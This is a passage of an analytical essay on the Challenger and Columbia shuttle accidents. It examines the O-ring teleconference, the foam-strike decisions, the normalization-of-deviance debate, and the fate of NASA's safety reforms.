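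That afternoon, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, had told his colleagues in Utah that the launch temperature should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision." During the break he argued with the NASA managers in Florida, saying he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55 degrees. McDonald thought that was absurd, because so much propellant could sit in extreme cold for hours and barely change temperature. He said he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. He also raised the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the ships that recovered the boosters. By his account, the managers told him the decision was not his concern.

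According to Aerossurance, McDonald told the commission about the teleconference. His earlier record was less clear-cut. He had sent NASA Thiokol's December 1985 request to close the O-ring problem, while noting that a full solution would take some time. Just before the break in the teleconference, he had also said that the second O-ring was in position to seal. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports that he later said he had meant to point out a danger to the first ring. Most listeners took the remark as a reason to launch.

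### Mulloy's defense

Mulloy argued that despite the cold, "we'd be taking essentially the same risk on January 28" as on every flight since erosion first appeared. Hot gas had got past the rings on warm days as well as cold ones. He expected the motor's pressure to force even a cold ring into place. If the first ring was too slow, he expected gas to reach the second and seat it before the joint opened.

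The argument that temperature didn't affect the joints failed once the commission included the undamaged flights. It found trouble in the field joints on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of twenty at 66 degrees or above. The argument that the second ring would serve as a backup was also weak, since that ring would be just as cold as the first. Boisjoly had warned that if the first ring sealed late, the second might be unable to seal.

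Mulloy denied putting pressure on Thiokol. He said that his best-known remark, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, was taken out of context. He had meant that a 53-degree rule might ground the shuttle until spring. He also pointed out that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. George Hardy said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, which gives this defense some support.

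At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. Mulloy warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the dispute over the seals. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, found this baffling. If he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he said, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy may have been hiding the dispute, but the omission also fits his claim that he considered the matter settled, because NASA had a written launch guideline for weather in the recovery area and none for the temperature of the joints.

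Mulloy had more to explain than any other manager, and his testimony is most persuasive where it counts against him. Two years after the accident, he told an interviewer that if engineers had made one fatal error, it was accepting the nozzle damage of April 1985. He said something was "drastically wrong" when people saw that much damage to a part that should have had none and concluded it was okay. He also acknowledged that once NASA expected erosion, it stopped treating erosion as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. These admissions are close to Vaughan's account.

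### The commission's explanation

The Presidential Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. It also concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

The communication failure on the night before the launch is well established. The launch director, the head of Kennedy Space Center, NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight, and Aldrich all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

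Aldrich described a different failure on the earlier flights. Projects had to log each anomaly and send it through his office for formal closure, but the booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no reports on it. The reporting system could not alert him to something the project had already redefined as normal. Vaughan makes a similar reply to the commission in *System Effects*: "Everyone at the agency knew about the two problems," the O-rings and Columbia's foam, and the question was how they defined the risk. Her reply works better for erosion in general than for the effect of cold. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence linking low temperatures to worse sealing from its August 1985 briefing for headquarters. Marshall's managers doubted the link, so they may have thought they were removing a mistake. Even so,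 they were choosing what headquarters would see, and structural secrecy does not explain that choice well.

The claim about pleasing a customer rests on circumstantial evidence. In December 1985 NASA set out rules for choosing a second supplier of booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly. Thiokol's existing contract offered up to 14 percent of its value for cost savings and timely delivery, and at most 1 percent for the company's safety record. But a major failure would bring a large penalty, so an executive who expected a failure had a financial reason to delay. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive on the call, testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to his thinking. But Lund said Marshall's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, and he then found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail. He said he should have noticed that the usual roles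 had switched.

### Did managers overrule people who saw the danger?

Allinson (1998) makes the harshest criticism of Vaughan in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of her book. He objects to her calling the launch a mistake, because the word hides a series of choices. NASA picked Thiokol's design although it had ranked last of four on engineering. Senior officials weakened the agency's safety system to save money. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings, and the night before the launch, the two engineers who knew most about the seals objected in vain. Allinson finds it "grotesque" to defend the managers by saying that they broke no reporting rules.

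Allinson also disputes Vaughan's description of the disaster as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that a complex system makes inevitable. He points out that Perrow did not think Challenger was one. If the accident was not inevitable, people with authority could have prevented it.

Allinson makes a stronger case about officials' responsibility than about what they believed. Officials who cut safety staff may deserve blame even if they did not see the danger in January 1986, and a manager can be at fault for a sincere belief if he reached it carelessly. Vaughan does not consistently treat disaster as unavoidable. In *System Effects*, she writes that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented.

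Better evidence that people kept quiet because of rank comes from Marshall's own engineers. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss that evening that he supported Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not tell Hardy, and Powers said he kept quiet on the call because "you don't override your chain of command." Hardy had told his advisers not to let him make a dumb mistake, but he never learned that Powers opposed launching. Another Marshall engineer, William Riehl, wrote in his notes that he was surprised to see Marshall wanting to fly when Thiokol did not. Riehl wrote this at the time, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, and it suggests that the discussion felt less routine than Vaughan's account implies.

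Vaughan criticizes the commission for leaving out "the consequent power that managers wielded over engineers," which stifled what engineers could contribute. But she argues that the engineers accepted this authority, and Boisjoly's remarks about the rights of management support this. Legitimate authority can still silence a correct warning, however, so the engineers' acceptance of it does not show that they had stopped seeing the danger.

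Powers also gave a clue to how the two explanations may fit together. Marshall's engineers had argued for a redesign before the shuttle flew. After managers turned them down "over and over," he recalled, "I think we just accepted" that the joint would not change. Some of the agreement in the later files may therefore have come from people who had given up arguing. Their silence would then have made it easier for managers to believe that the joint was safe. (*The Challenger Accident* also calls the teleconference a classic case of groupthink, in which a group's cohesion crowds out serious examination of alternatives, and Mulloy himself used the word before a Senate committee.)

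### Fine-tuning until something breaks

Starbuck and Milliken's *Challenger* (1988) combined changing beliefs with conflict between engineers and managers eight years before Vaughan's book. In their account, repeated success and gradual acclimatization make people more confident that the next attempt will work. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and as both try to learn from experience, they keep adjusting the system. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and argue that it lowers the chance of success and continues until a serious failure.

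Several changes in the shuttle program had a sensible purpose, and the flights that followed seemed to confirm that they were harmless. In 1983, after NASA had declared the shuttle operational, the program office in Houston streamlined its reporting rules, and Marshall no longer had to report most problems with hardware that was solely its responsibility. The stronger leak check was partly a way to avoid the expense of taking boosters apart after a failed test, but it made erosion more common.

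This account explains the years of acceptance well without assuming that anyone was reckless or blind, but it explains the night before the launch less completely. Starbuck and Milliken would expect engineers and managers to see the decision differently, and Mason's request that Lund put on his management hat fits that. But Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, and its engineers tried to set the limit exactly where past experience ended. Confidence from earlier successes doesn't explain why they lost the argument, but the rank of the people in the room and the reversed burden of proof do.

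The claim that fine-tuning continues until something breaks also seems too strong. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 new steel booster segments with an extra lip designed to stop the joint from opening. If NASA had fitted them in time, the drift might have ended without a disaster. The order also suggests that NASA still saw some danger, since its managers thought the problem serious enough to buy new hardware, though not to stop flying in the meantime.

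### Why the dispute matters for prevention

Protecting dissenters does little when people no longer see a danger, because few people dissent. This was roughly the situation in 1984. Mulloy recalled that nobody ever recommended that NASA stop flights until it could eliminate the erosion. Even in mid-January 1986, Thiokol's seal team did not describe the joint as too hazardous to fly in its formal presentations. Robert Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who privately wanted to stop shipping motors, might have used a protected channel, but most of his colleagues would have had no such warning to send.

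On the night before the launch, Boisjoly, Thompson, McDonald and Powers already saw the danger, so more training in recognizing it would have added little. They needed a way to reach somebody who could stop the countdown. The launch director testified that NASA would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known of Thiokol's concern. That is easy to say after an accident, but before the main call began, Lovingood had suggested alerting Aldrich.

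Neither remedy shifts the burden of proof. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held on Challenger's last flight. A rule requiring NASA to have positive evidence of safety before launching outside tested conditions would have given Boisjoly's suspicion more force and depended less on anyone feeling alarmed. But somebody would still have to decide which conditions counted as tested, and on the night before the launch Mulloy and McDonald could not agree on what the 40-degree limit meant.

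## The Columbia board's findings on foam strikes and NASA's culture

Before the loss of Columbia, as before Challenger, NASA had come to accept repeated damage to its shuttles. Foam had been hitting them since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had recorded many of the strikes, discussed them in its reviews and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board spent seven months investigating why flights had continued and why managers had decided, while the crew was still in orbit, that a large strike on the left wing was harmless.

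### Why the board looked beyond the foam

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated NASA's culture as a cause in its own right, with "as much to do with this accident as the foam." It defined culture as an institution's values, norms, beliefs and practices, including the assumptions employees make as they work. Accident investigators often stop after finding the part that broke and the person closest to it. The board thought this leads organizations to fix the part, retrain or replace the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

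The board gave NASA's culture and the foam strike equal weight as causes of the accident. This was a judgment about what NASA needed to fix, because the board could test how wing panels stood up to foam but could not test whether a different culture would have changed the outcome. To support its judgment, the board used NASA's slides, e-mails, console logs, meeting transcripts and interviews, and tried to look at each foam strike as engineers had seen it at the time. It also had NASA review old launch images, which revealed two previously unnoticed losses of foam from the bipod ramp.

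The board drew on two schools of accident research to help interpret its findings. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed organization can run dangerous technology without catastrophe, while Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. The board thought neither theory entirely suited Columbia, so it borrowed from both.

Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, so its report is not fully independent confirmation of her theory. The chapter comparing the two accidents uses her term "normalization of deviance," cites her book repeatedly, and describes the foam strikes as mixed, weak and routine signals, as she had described the O-ring damage.

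The documents the board relied on are more independent of Vaughan than its interpretation of them is. NASA staff wrote the key slides and emails before anyone knew how the mission would end, and the board reprinted many of them, so readers can check its conclusions. Some of them also fit Vaughan's account badly, which makes it less likely that the board chose its evidence to suit her. The report is therefore strong evidence of what people at NASA did, but weaker evidence that her theory best explains it.

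### Foam becomes a repair job

NASA's original rules prohibited almost all foam loss. The specification that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted read, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank," except for normal wear from heating. Designers expected nothing substantial to hit the orbiter, so they required its heat protection to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

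The first shuttle flight broke the rule against debris damage. Technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the vehicle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance. But Columbia had returned safely, and by 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, cited foam to the Challenger commission as an example of how well his program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had damaged an orbiter, and his staff had discussed with its manufacturer how much damage would be acceptable, given what crews could repair, although the written rule still allowed none.

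The table lists the main foam losses before Columbia's last flight, along with one case of wing damage whose source NASA never established.

| Launch | Loss or damage | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Jun 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp | Closed after crews repaired the tiles |
| 9 Jan 1990 | Patches of foam up to 28 inches across, the largest reaching into the ramp | Closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
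| 22 Jan 1992 | Two patches 8 to 12 inches across, elsewhere on the tank | Still open when the next shuttle flew |
| 24 Mar 1992 | Two gouges in a panel on the right wing's front edge | "Unexplained", "most likely orbital debris" |
| 25 Jun 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp | "Accepted flight risk" (one office), "not considered a flight or safety issue" (another) |
| 22 Oct 1992 | 8-by-4-inch corner of the ramp | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
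| 8 Apr 1993 | Foam from elsewhere on the tank | "In-family" |
| 4 Mar 1994 | 1-by-3-inch piece of the ramp | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| 19 Nov 1997 | Many small pieces, with 109 marks on the orbiter over an inch long | Closed once losses fell to an "acceptable level" |
| 7 Oct 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | An "action" to find the cause, with no anomaly declared |

In 1983 NASA closed the case because technicians had repaired the orbiter. The review papers for the next flight did not mention preventing foam loss. In 1990 engineers looked for a cause. They suspected that gas trapped in the foam expanded during ascent and blew pieces off, so they made small holes to let it out. NASA had not done enough to check this explanation. Experiments for the board later suggested that other mechanisms might be involved, and when investigators cut open ramps on unused tanks, they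 found hidden defects.

NASA called a problem "in-family" if it had seen, analyzed and understood that type of problem before. In 1997 the foam damage was bad enough for NASA to call it "out-of-family". Engineers traced the unusually early shedding to a new gas used in making the foam. Over nine more flights they sanded the foam thinner and added vent holes, and then NASA closed the anomaly. The board pointed out that these changes had only returned foam loss to its previous level. NASA had come to treat that level, rather than no debris, as its baseline.

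Foam damage was easy to treat as routine maintenance because NASA had expected from the start to replace tiles between flights and had budgeted for it. Around 1990 staff began calling it a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how soon an orbiter could fly again. That made sense for small marks on tiles but not for damage to the wing's front edge. The gouges of March 1992 showed that debris could reach that area. Laboratory tests found steel, aluminum and titanium in the gouges, so foam probably didn't cause them. But NASA's safety office was still worried two days before the next launch.

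The clearest warning about debris in general came from a material other than foam. In December 1988, about 85 seconds into Atlantis's STS-27R flight, a large piece of debris, probably heat-resistant coating from a booster's nose cap, hit the orbiter. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later said that Atlantis "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." Inspectors counted 707 marks after landing, 298 of them over an inch long. One tile had come off, exposing the metal beneath to the heat of reentry. That spot happened to have a thick aluminum plate covering an antenna, and Gibson thought that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

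This was a near miss, and NASA fixed its immediate cause by switching to a better coating. But NASA's investigators had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate sources of debris or limit the damage debris could do. NASA kept working on the foam but did little to make the orbiter more resistant to impacts.

### STS-112 and a rationale based on past success

Columbia's last mission, STS-107, flew after STS-112 and STS-113 despite its lower number. On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a piece of ramp foam broke loose and hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank. The foam left a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation.

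The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The declaration would have required an answer before the next launch. A control board under Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, after STS-113's scheduled launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after STS-107, so NASA planned to fly two missions before learning why the foam had come off.

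Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review on 31 October. According to his slides, foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue" and the tank was safe to fly with "no new concerns (and no added risk)". The slides listed several reasons: the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, its builders each had more than 20 years of experience, and the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights."

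The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this rationale "seriously flawed." The claim about the design was false because NASA had changed the ramp. The builders' experience did not reduce the chance of another loss, and the slide listed the tank that had just shed foam on STS-112 among their work. An unchanged probability of foam loss was not reassuring, since foam had come off the ramp on the previous flight. The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on, a figure the board rejected. No engineering analysis supported the recommendation. No strike had yet destroyed an orbiter, but the safe landings did not show what would happen if a large piece hit a weak spot.

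At the review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the rationale and asked for a hazard assessment. The participants then agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". These labels contradicted each other under NASA's definitions, but either one allowed the shuttle to fly. Both also required NASA to understand the problem, which it did not.

The new wording formally admitted a danger but had little practical effect. NASA did not change the tank, update the existing hazard report on debris, or test what ramp foam would do to a wing panel. During Columbia's flight less than three months later, managers again said foam was not a safety-of-flight issue.

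The lower classification also meant that reviewers did not have to discuss the STS-112 foam loss before STS-107, because program rules required them to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The readiness papers for STS-107 did not mention the loss. The board thought a discussion might have made managers more alert to the strike on Columbia. That is plausible, although reviewers who had accepted the October rationale might well have accepted it again in January.

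### The deadline for Node 2

NASA had strong reasons not to delay STS-113. The flight had to bring home a space station crew that was approaching its 180-day limit in orbit. A delay past early December would also have threatened the planned launch of Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004.

The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA's leaders saw the Node 2 date as a way to win back the trust of the White House and Congress. To meet it, NASA had to launch ten shuttles in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the plan depended on staff working through the holidays and on hiring a third shift, and managers still expected the launch to be one to two months late. STS-107 was not a station flight, but NASA planned to modify Columbia for station flights immediately afterward.

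Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the board sided with them. One worker said of the pressure that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does."

The board concluded only that the Node 2 deadline "may well have subtly influenced" the handling of the foam strikes. It cited no document showing that anyone downgraded the STS-112 foam loss to protect that date. NASA had also grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002 to deal with technical problems, despite the deadline. As with the O-rings, schedule pressure probably mattered most when people already thought a problem was minor.

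### The damage model

Analysts noticed the strike on Columbia on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. That afternoon, before the strike had been analyzed, someone wrote in a console log that managers had little concern and that the work could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

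They used Crater, an equation that predicted how deep a projectile would penetrate a tile. Engineers had first developed it during the Apollo program for impacts by tiny meteoroids:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth of penetration, and *L*, *d* and ρ<sub>P</sub> are the projectile's length, diameter and density. *V* is the projectile's speed perpendicular to the tile, and *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S*<sub>T</sub> and ρ<sub>T</sub> are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so the equation was reliable only for impacts like those in the tests.

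The tests behind Crater, the model used to predict tile damage, had used projectiles of up to three cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced California team.

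Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of reentry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made in tests with small debris, and because the equation left out a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Both arguments were reasonable for small debris, but nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large.

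For the wing's front edge, the team used a similar equation that earlier engineers had calibrated with ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate the edge's panels at angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. The team concentrated on the tiles and did no further analysis of the front-edge panels, where the fatal hole was.

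### The requests for pictures

Photographs could have reduced the uncertainty, and engineers tried three times to get them. On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, for military images of the wing in orbit. On 21 January Bob White, a contractor's manager, raised the idea with Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. The same day, the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, asked their NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to request images. He wrote to his engineering managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

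Hale asked the military to start planning the next morning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team responsible for the flight, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images. None of them did, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that it wanted pictures. The team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's.

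The engineers also heard that they would need to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. When the board asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. To get the pictures, they had to show that the wing was in danger, which they could not do without the pictures. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

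Taking pictures would have been a small burden compared with delaying a launch. Ham was concerned that turning the orbiter would interrupt its science experiments, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's images could be. NASA studied the options for helping the crew only after the accident, at the board's request. It considered a rescue by Atlantis and an improvised repair in orbit, and the board thought such efforts might have saved the crew. In 1988, Mission Control had asked the STS-27R crew to inspect Atlantis almost at once. Columbia had no robot arm on its last flight, which made outside images more important.

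### What the managers believed

Managers thought that foam could sometimes be dangerous. On 22 January Ham asked whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and explained that it could damage the orbiter badly enough to cause structural failure during reentry. Calvin Schomburg, the tile specialist whom managers trusted most, wrote that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle if it struck one of several hundred critical tiles. Based on past flights, he expected only a few gouges from this strike. Managers did not seem to notice that his expertise did not cover the panels along the wing's front edge.

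Ham attended the STS-113 review in October without objecting to the rationale for flying with foam loss, but on 21 January she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." This fits poorly with the idea that years of safe flights had left managers unable to see a bad argument. She may have thought the argument was bad but the conclusion was right. She was largely concerned with the next flight, STS-114, for which she was also responsible. If NASA could no longer justify flying with foam loss, it would have to delay STS-114 and possibly Node 2.

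On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to a room so full that engineers lined the hallway. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the warning that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces appeared at the bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that a better title would have made clear that the models were irrelevant. A manager then cut the 40-minute briefing to about three minutes for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no safety-of-flight issue, and the official minutes left out the discussion. The night before the briefing, a flight director had told Columbia's commander and pilot that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that reporters might ask about it.

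The engineers did not predict disaster either. After more analysis, Rocha wrote on 26 January that there was no safety-of-flight issue, and the next day he and several colleagues told a manager they agreed. Most of them still wanted pictures. Two landing-gear specialists were worried enough to arrange after-hours simulations of a landing with flat tires, but their concerns never reached Ham's team.

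In the board's view, managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, as managers had on the night before the Challenger launch. A rule requiring evidence of safety would have delayed that launch in 1986, but Columbia's crew was already in orbit in 2003, so the same rule would have required NASA to inspect the wing.

### NASA's culture

The board had expected to find a strong safety organization at NASA after the Challenger commission's criticisms, but it found that the shuttle program paid for the safety staff responsible for checking its work. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and headquarters at important points in the safety process, so he sometimes had to assess his own activities. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but mostly listened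 and agreed.

NASA's information systems also made it harder to notice a pattern. Its main problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies, so when managers judged a strike minor, they also kept it out of the record that might have revealed a trend. Another list covered 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. With so many waivers in place, one more accepted risk was unlikely to attract much attention.

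The board faulted NASA both for rigid obedience to procedure and for decisions made outside the rules. In practice, the rules constrained engineers more than managers. Engineers had to use the proper channels and support their concerns with numbers, and some told investigators that they feared ridicule for speaking up. Ham's team met five times in 16 days, although program rules required daily meetings, and relied heavily on Schomburg's informal advice. This evidence supports critics of Vaughan who emphasize managers' power. It also suggests that changing what people believe about a risk may not be enough if they have little authority to act on it. The board recommended giving control of technical requirements to people independent of the program's managers, as the Navy did for its submarines.

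### How the two accidents compare

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The shuttle's designers had predicted neither O-ring erosion nor foam strikes. In each case, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued, the first decision to tolerate the damage set a precedent for later ones. Before Challenger, analysts explained away unusually bad O-ring damage from the January 1985 launch, which followed record cold, and before Columbia they explained away an unusually bad foam strike on STS-112.

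The board sometimes overstated the parallels between Challenger and Columbia. It wrote that before Challenger, NASA had downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to Criticality 1R, but the Presidential Commission had recorded the opposite change. The problem in the O-ring case was therefore more that people discounted a high official classification than that NASA lowered it.

Before Challenger, booster engineers had written warnings and tested how much erosion an O-ring could withstand. The board found no similar record of growing alarm about foam, and NASA had never tested what ramp foam would do to a wing panel. Foam is therefore the purer example of normalization, because so few people objected and they had so little analysis to reassure them.

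The final decisions were also made differently. The Challenger teleconference involved 34 people and ended in a few hours. After the strike on Columbia, engineers at several centers had about two weeks to exchange e-mails, form groups and run calculations, but many of their concerns never reached Ham. No safety officer took part in the 1986 teleconference, and the several who were present in 2003 said little. NASA did not inspect Columbia's wing, despite having more time, more participants and safety officers in the room.

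This consistency supports Vaughan's account, because the same pattern appeared with different hardware and mostly different people. But both accidents happened at one agency, with one type of vehicle and under similar political pressure to fly more for less money. They are closer to two observations of the same organization than to two separate tests of a general theory.

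## What happened to NASA's reforms after each accident

NASA had promised to change after Challenger, so the loss of Columbia is evidence of how well its reforms worked. That evidence is limited because it comes from a single agency, and nobody knows how many accidents the reforms prevented or what NASA would have been like in 2003 without them.

### From Challenger to Columbia

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made nine recommendations. Some concerned equipment or flight operations, such as landing safety and crew escape. The table covers the recommendations on the booster joint and on how NASA judged and reported risk.

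| Recommendation in 1986 | What NASA did | Situation by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the joint and test it at all operating temperatures | Redesigned it while the shuttle stayed grounded for 32 months | The new joint had caused no accident |
| Give the program manager authority over shuttle work at the centers | Moved program management from Houston to headquarters | Back in Houston since 1996 |
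| Create a safety office with direct authority over all safety work | Created the office without that authority | Programs still paid the staff who checked them |
| Review all critical parts and track trends in problems | Shortened the list of critical parts and recorded all anomalies | Trend analysis had deteriorated |
| Match the flight rate to resources | Promised to put safety ahead of schedule | Space station deadlines drove the schedule |
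| Stop Marshall's managers from keeping problems to themselves | Replaced managers and let engineers attend every level of the readiness review | Engineers' worries about Columbia's wing still did not reach the top |

NASA started cutting costs soon after the shuttle returned to flight in 1988. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes a plan from early 1991 to save 3 to 5 percent of the shuttle budget each year. The plan grew out of a feeling that NASA had overreacted to the Challenger commission and built a bloated safety program. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The number of NASA headquarters staff working on the shuttle dropped from 120 to 12.

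In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organization. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group, replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having a government team and a contractor team check each other's work.

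NASA took Kraft's advice and in October 1996 signed a contract that gave much of the work of running the shuttle, including many safety inspections, to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of NASA's main contractors. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, but it also kept 35 percent of any savings. That year NASA also moved program management back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle program at headquarters, argued that this would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger, and he resigned when he lost the argument.

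After Challenger, NASA stopped calling the shuttle "operational", but it still planned as if the shuttle could fly on or near any date it set. In 2001 a senior official told Congress that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. NASA's leaders did accept before Columbia that the staff cuts had gone too far, and by 2000 they had started hiring again.

### Why the pattern came back

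Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA fixed what the Challenger commission had blamed, mostly individual managers and faulty procedures, by moving the managers out and rewriting the procedures. The commission also criticized schedule pressure but attributed it to NASA's leaders. The White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget and approved its goals, did not have to change anything. They later expected NASA to build a space station without enough money, and the old pressures undid many of the improvements.

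NASA's leaders still tended to look for individuals to blame after Columbia. After Vaughan gave a talk at headquarters on changing the agency's culture, two administrators pointed out to her that an engineer in each accident had tried hard to prevent it and then backed down when managers resisted. They asked why replacing those engineers was not the solution.

Forgetting is a simpler explanation, but it can't be the only one, because NASA made the largest cuts deliberately, over the objections of people like O'Connor and Garcia who remembered Challenger well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) did predict that the energy NASA gained from the accident "will inevitably dissipate over time." Vaughan admits that nobody can tell how much ordinary forgetting contributed after Challenger.

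But Vaughan may be too easy on NASA's leaders. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for human spaceflight, and NASA's budget stopped growing. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted, NASA could have dropped a major program. Its leaders kept all the major programs and tried to run them more cheaply.

NASA never gave its safety office the authority that the commission had recommended, so nobody knows whether an office with that authority would have stopped the foam strikes. The failure of these reforms therefore does not show that independent oversight is ineffective.

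### The reforms after Columbia

The Columbia board wanted changes that would last after vigilance faded. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control all technical requirements and waivers, with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also repeated the earlier call for a headquarters safety office with direct authority, and asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress.

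When the board announced that it would recommend a new safety center, NASA began setting one up before seeing the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center was not the independent authority the board had in mind, so NASA had to work on creating that authority separately. But the center would address normalization directly by going back to the start of the shuttle program and reviewing recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. Someone who looks at the whole history at once has a better chance of noticing a trend than a team preparing for the next launch. Vaughan doubted that the center would have enough influence to overturn judgments that NASA had held for years.

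NASA also tried to measure and change its culture. In December 2003 it gave contractors three weeks to submit proposals, then extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. The winning bidder, Behavioral Science Technology, surveyed employees, but only 40 percent responded. Vaughan thought a survey was a poor tool because employees can be blind to the assumptions they share. The company then focused on training managers to listen and engineers to speak up, which did not address budgets, schedules or the distribution of power. Vaughan was writing while the reforms were still under way, so the flights that followed are a better test of them.

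### STS-114 and STS-121

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005 as STS-114, the first flight after Columbia. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound broke off a long ramp on the side of the external tank but missed the orbiter. NASA had considered removing the ramp before the flight but decided it was safe.

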